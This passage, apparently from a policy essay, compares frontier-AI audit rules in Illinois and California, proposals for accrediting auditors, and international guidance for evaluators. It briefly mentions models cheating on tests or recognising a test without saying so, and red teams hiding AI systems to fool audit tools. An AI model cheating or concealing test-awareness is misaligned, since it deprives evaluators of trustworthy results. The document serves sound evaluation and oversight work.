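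The Illinois wording allows this, because an auditor can show competence through experience "employing or contracting with" safety experts. This is a fairly weak test, since it covers whom the firm has hired and not how well those people judge evidence. Under the audit provisions, the developer chooses the auditor without prior approval by the state. Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that there were no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

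In California, the state chooses the verification organisations. Its agency must convene working groups to identify standards and develop criteria and procedures. An earlier draft of SB 813 covered both compliance and adequacy. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an audit could check a system against state law or against an "advanced safety standard".

Under the first version of the bill, if an approved private body had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed in injury lawsuits that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The official summary of the enacted version, as CalMatters reproduces it, does not include this presumption. Brundage and colleagues give a good reason to be cautious about such protection, arguing that a broad shield from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would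 leave almost everyone worse off.

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers. The lowest tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could earn further endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still do technical work in a limited role. Academic researchers could train to become auditors, which would ease the shortage of qualified people.

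Accreditation would keep out people who lack basic knowledge, but it is less certain to identify good judges. An exam about audit methods would mostly show that someone knows the methods. In the repliCATS studies, qualifications and quiz scores were mostly poor guides to how accurately people judged social science, though those studies were small and auditing an AI company is a different task.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, subject to government approval, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their credentials. Several governments could appoint its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to make the body harder for the industry or any one government to capture.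 Creating it would require legislation and probably take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good auditors are.

They suggest measuring quality in two ways, by checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence and by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, much as Gujarat's technicians repeated a sample of pollution readings. Repetition would expose careless or dishonest work. Agreement is a weaker sign of accuracy, because auditors with the same training may share blind spots, as the experienced forecasters of the COVID-19 preprints may have.

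### International guidance for evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The network's guidance is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers.

Much of the advice is meant to keep evaluators from fooling themselves. An evaluator usually has to adjust the prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and if they do this on the same questions they use for the reported score, some of the improvement will be luck. The network therefore recommends dividing a test into three parts: two to five questions for exploring, about 70% to 80% for tuning the setup, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. SCORE's top accuracy figures lacked this safeguard.

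The network also tells evaluators to run several trials per question, keep full logs, report uncertainty and read transcripts for signs that a model cheated or recognised a test. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

One of the network's recommendations could make outside tests less independent. Evaluators may accidentally test a degraded copy of a model, so the network advises them to compare their results on a few questions with the developer's or other published scores, and to investigate large differences. The check is useful, but an evaluator who looks for errors only when the results differ from the developer's will miss any error that produces the same number. Checking a random sample of the results that agree would help.

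The guidance leaves out many of the hardest tests: attempts to break safeguards, tests of how AI agents perform and how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much AI helps people. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so an evaluator who followed all of it would still have no guidance on whether a model's score supports a claim that catastrophic risk is low.

### Tests with known answers

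When a language model grades the answers, the network does require one kind of accuracy check, in which evaluators compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements. The Illinois audit provisions include no comparable check for human assessors, and do not require auditors to show that they can tell a sound safety case from a flawed one. New York's law does not require audits.

Some of the proposals come close to measuring reviewers' accuracy. Homewood and colleagues give an example of a five-level scale for grading a company's forecasts of when its models will cross capability thresholds. At the highest level, the forecasts are as accurate as a superforecaster's, and the reviewer can recalculate the company's Brier score. This would measure the developer's accuracy, not the reviewer's, and companies often aim only for the third level, which does not mention tracking accuracy.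 Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to fool audit technology, for example by faking records or building a hidden AI system. The test would have a correct answer because those teams would know what they had hidden, but it would mainly test the tools.

An accrediting body could use the same method to test people, by planting serious errors in some of a set of safety reports and asking candidates which reports are flawed. If a good assessor catches 90% of flawed reports and a poor one catches 60%, then with ten flawed reports and a pass mark of eight, the good assessor would pass 93% of the time and the poor one 17%. With twenty flawed reports and a pass mark of sixteen, the figures would be 96% and 5%. The exam would also need plenty of sound reports and a limit on false alarms, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything.

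Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and they cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of, so an assessor who passed might still misjudge a new kind of risk. But a firm that missed half the planted errors would be a poor choice for a statutory audit, and at present a developer in Illinois could hire such a firm without anyone knowing how poorly it detects errors. California's agency has until January 2028 to finish its work on selecting verification organisations, so it still has time to add such an exam.
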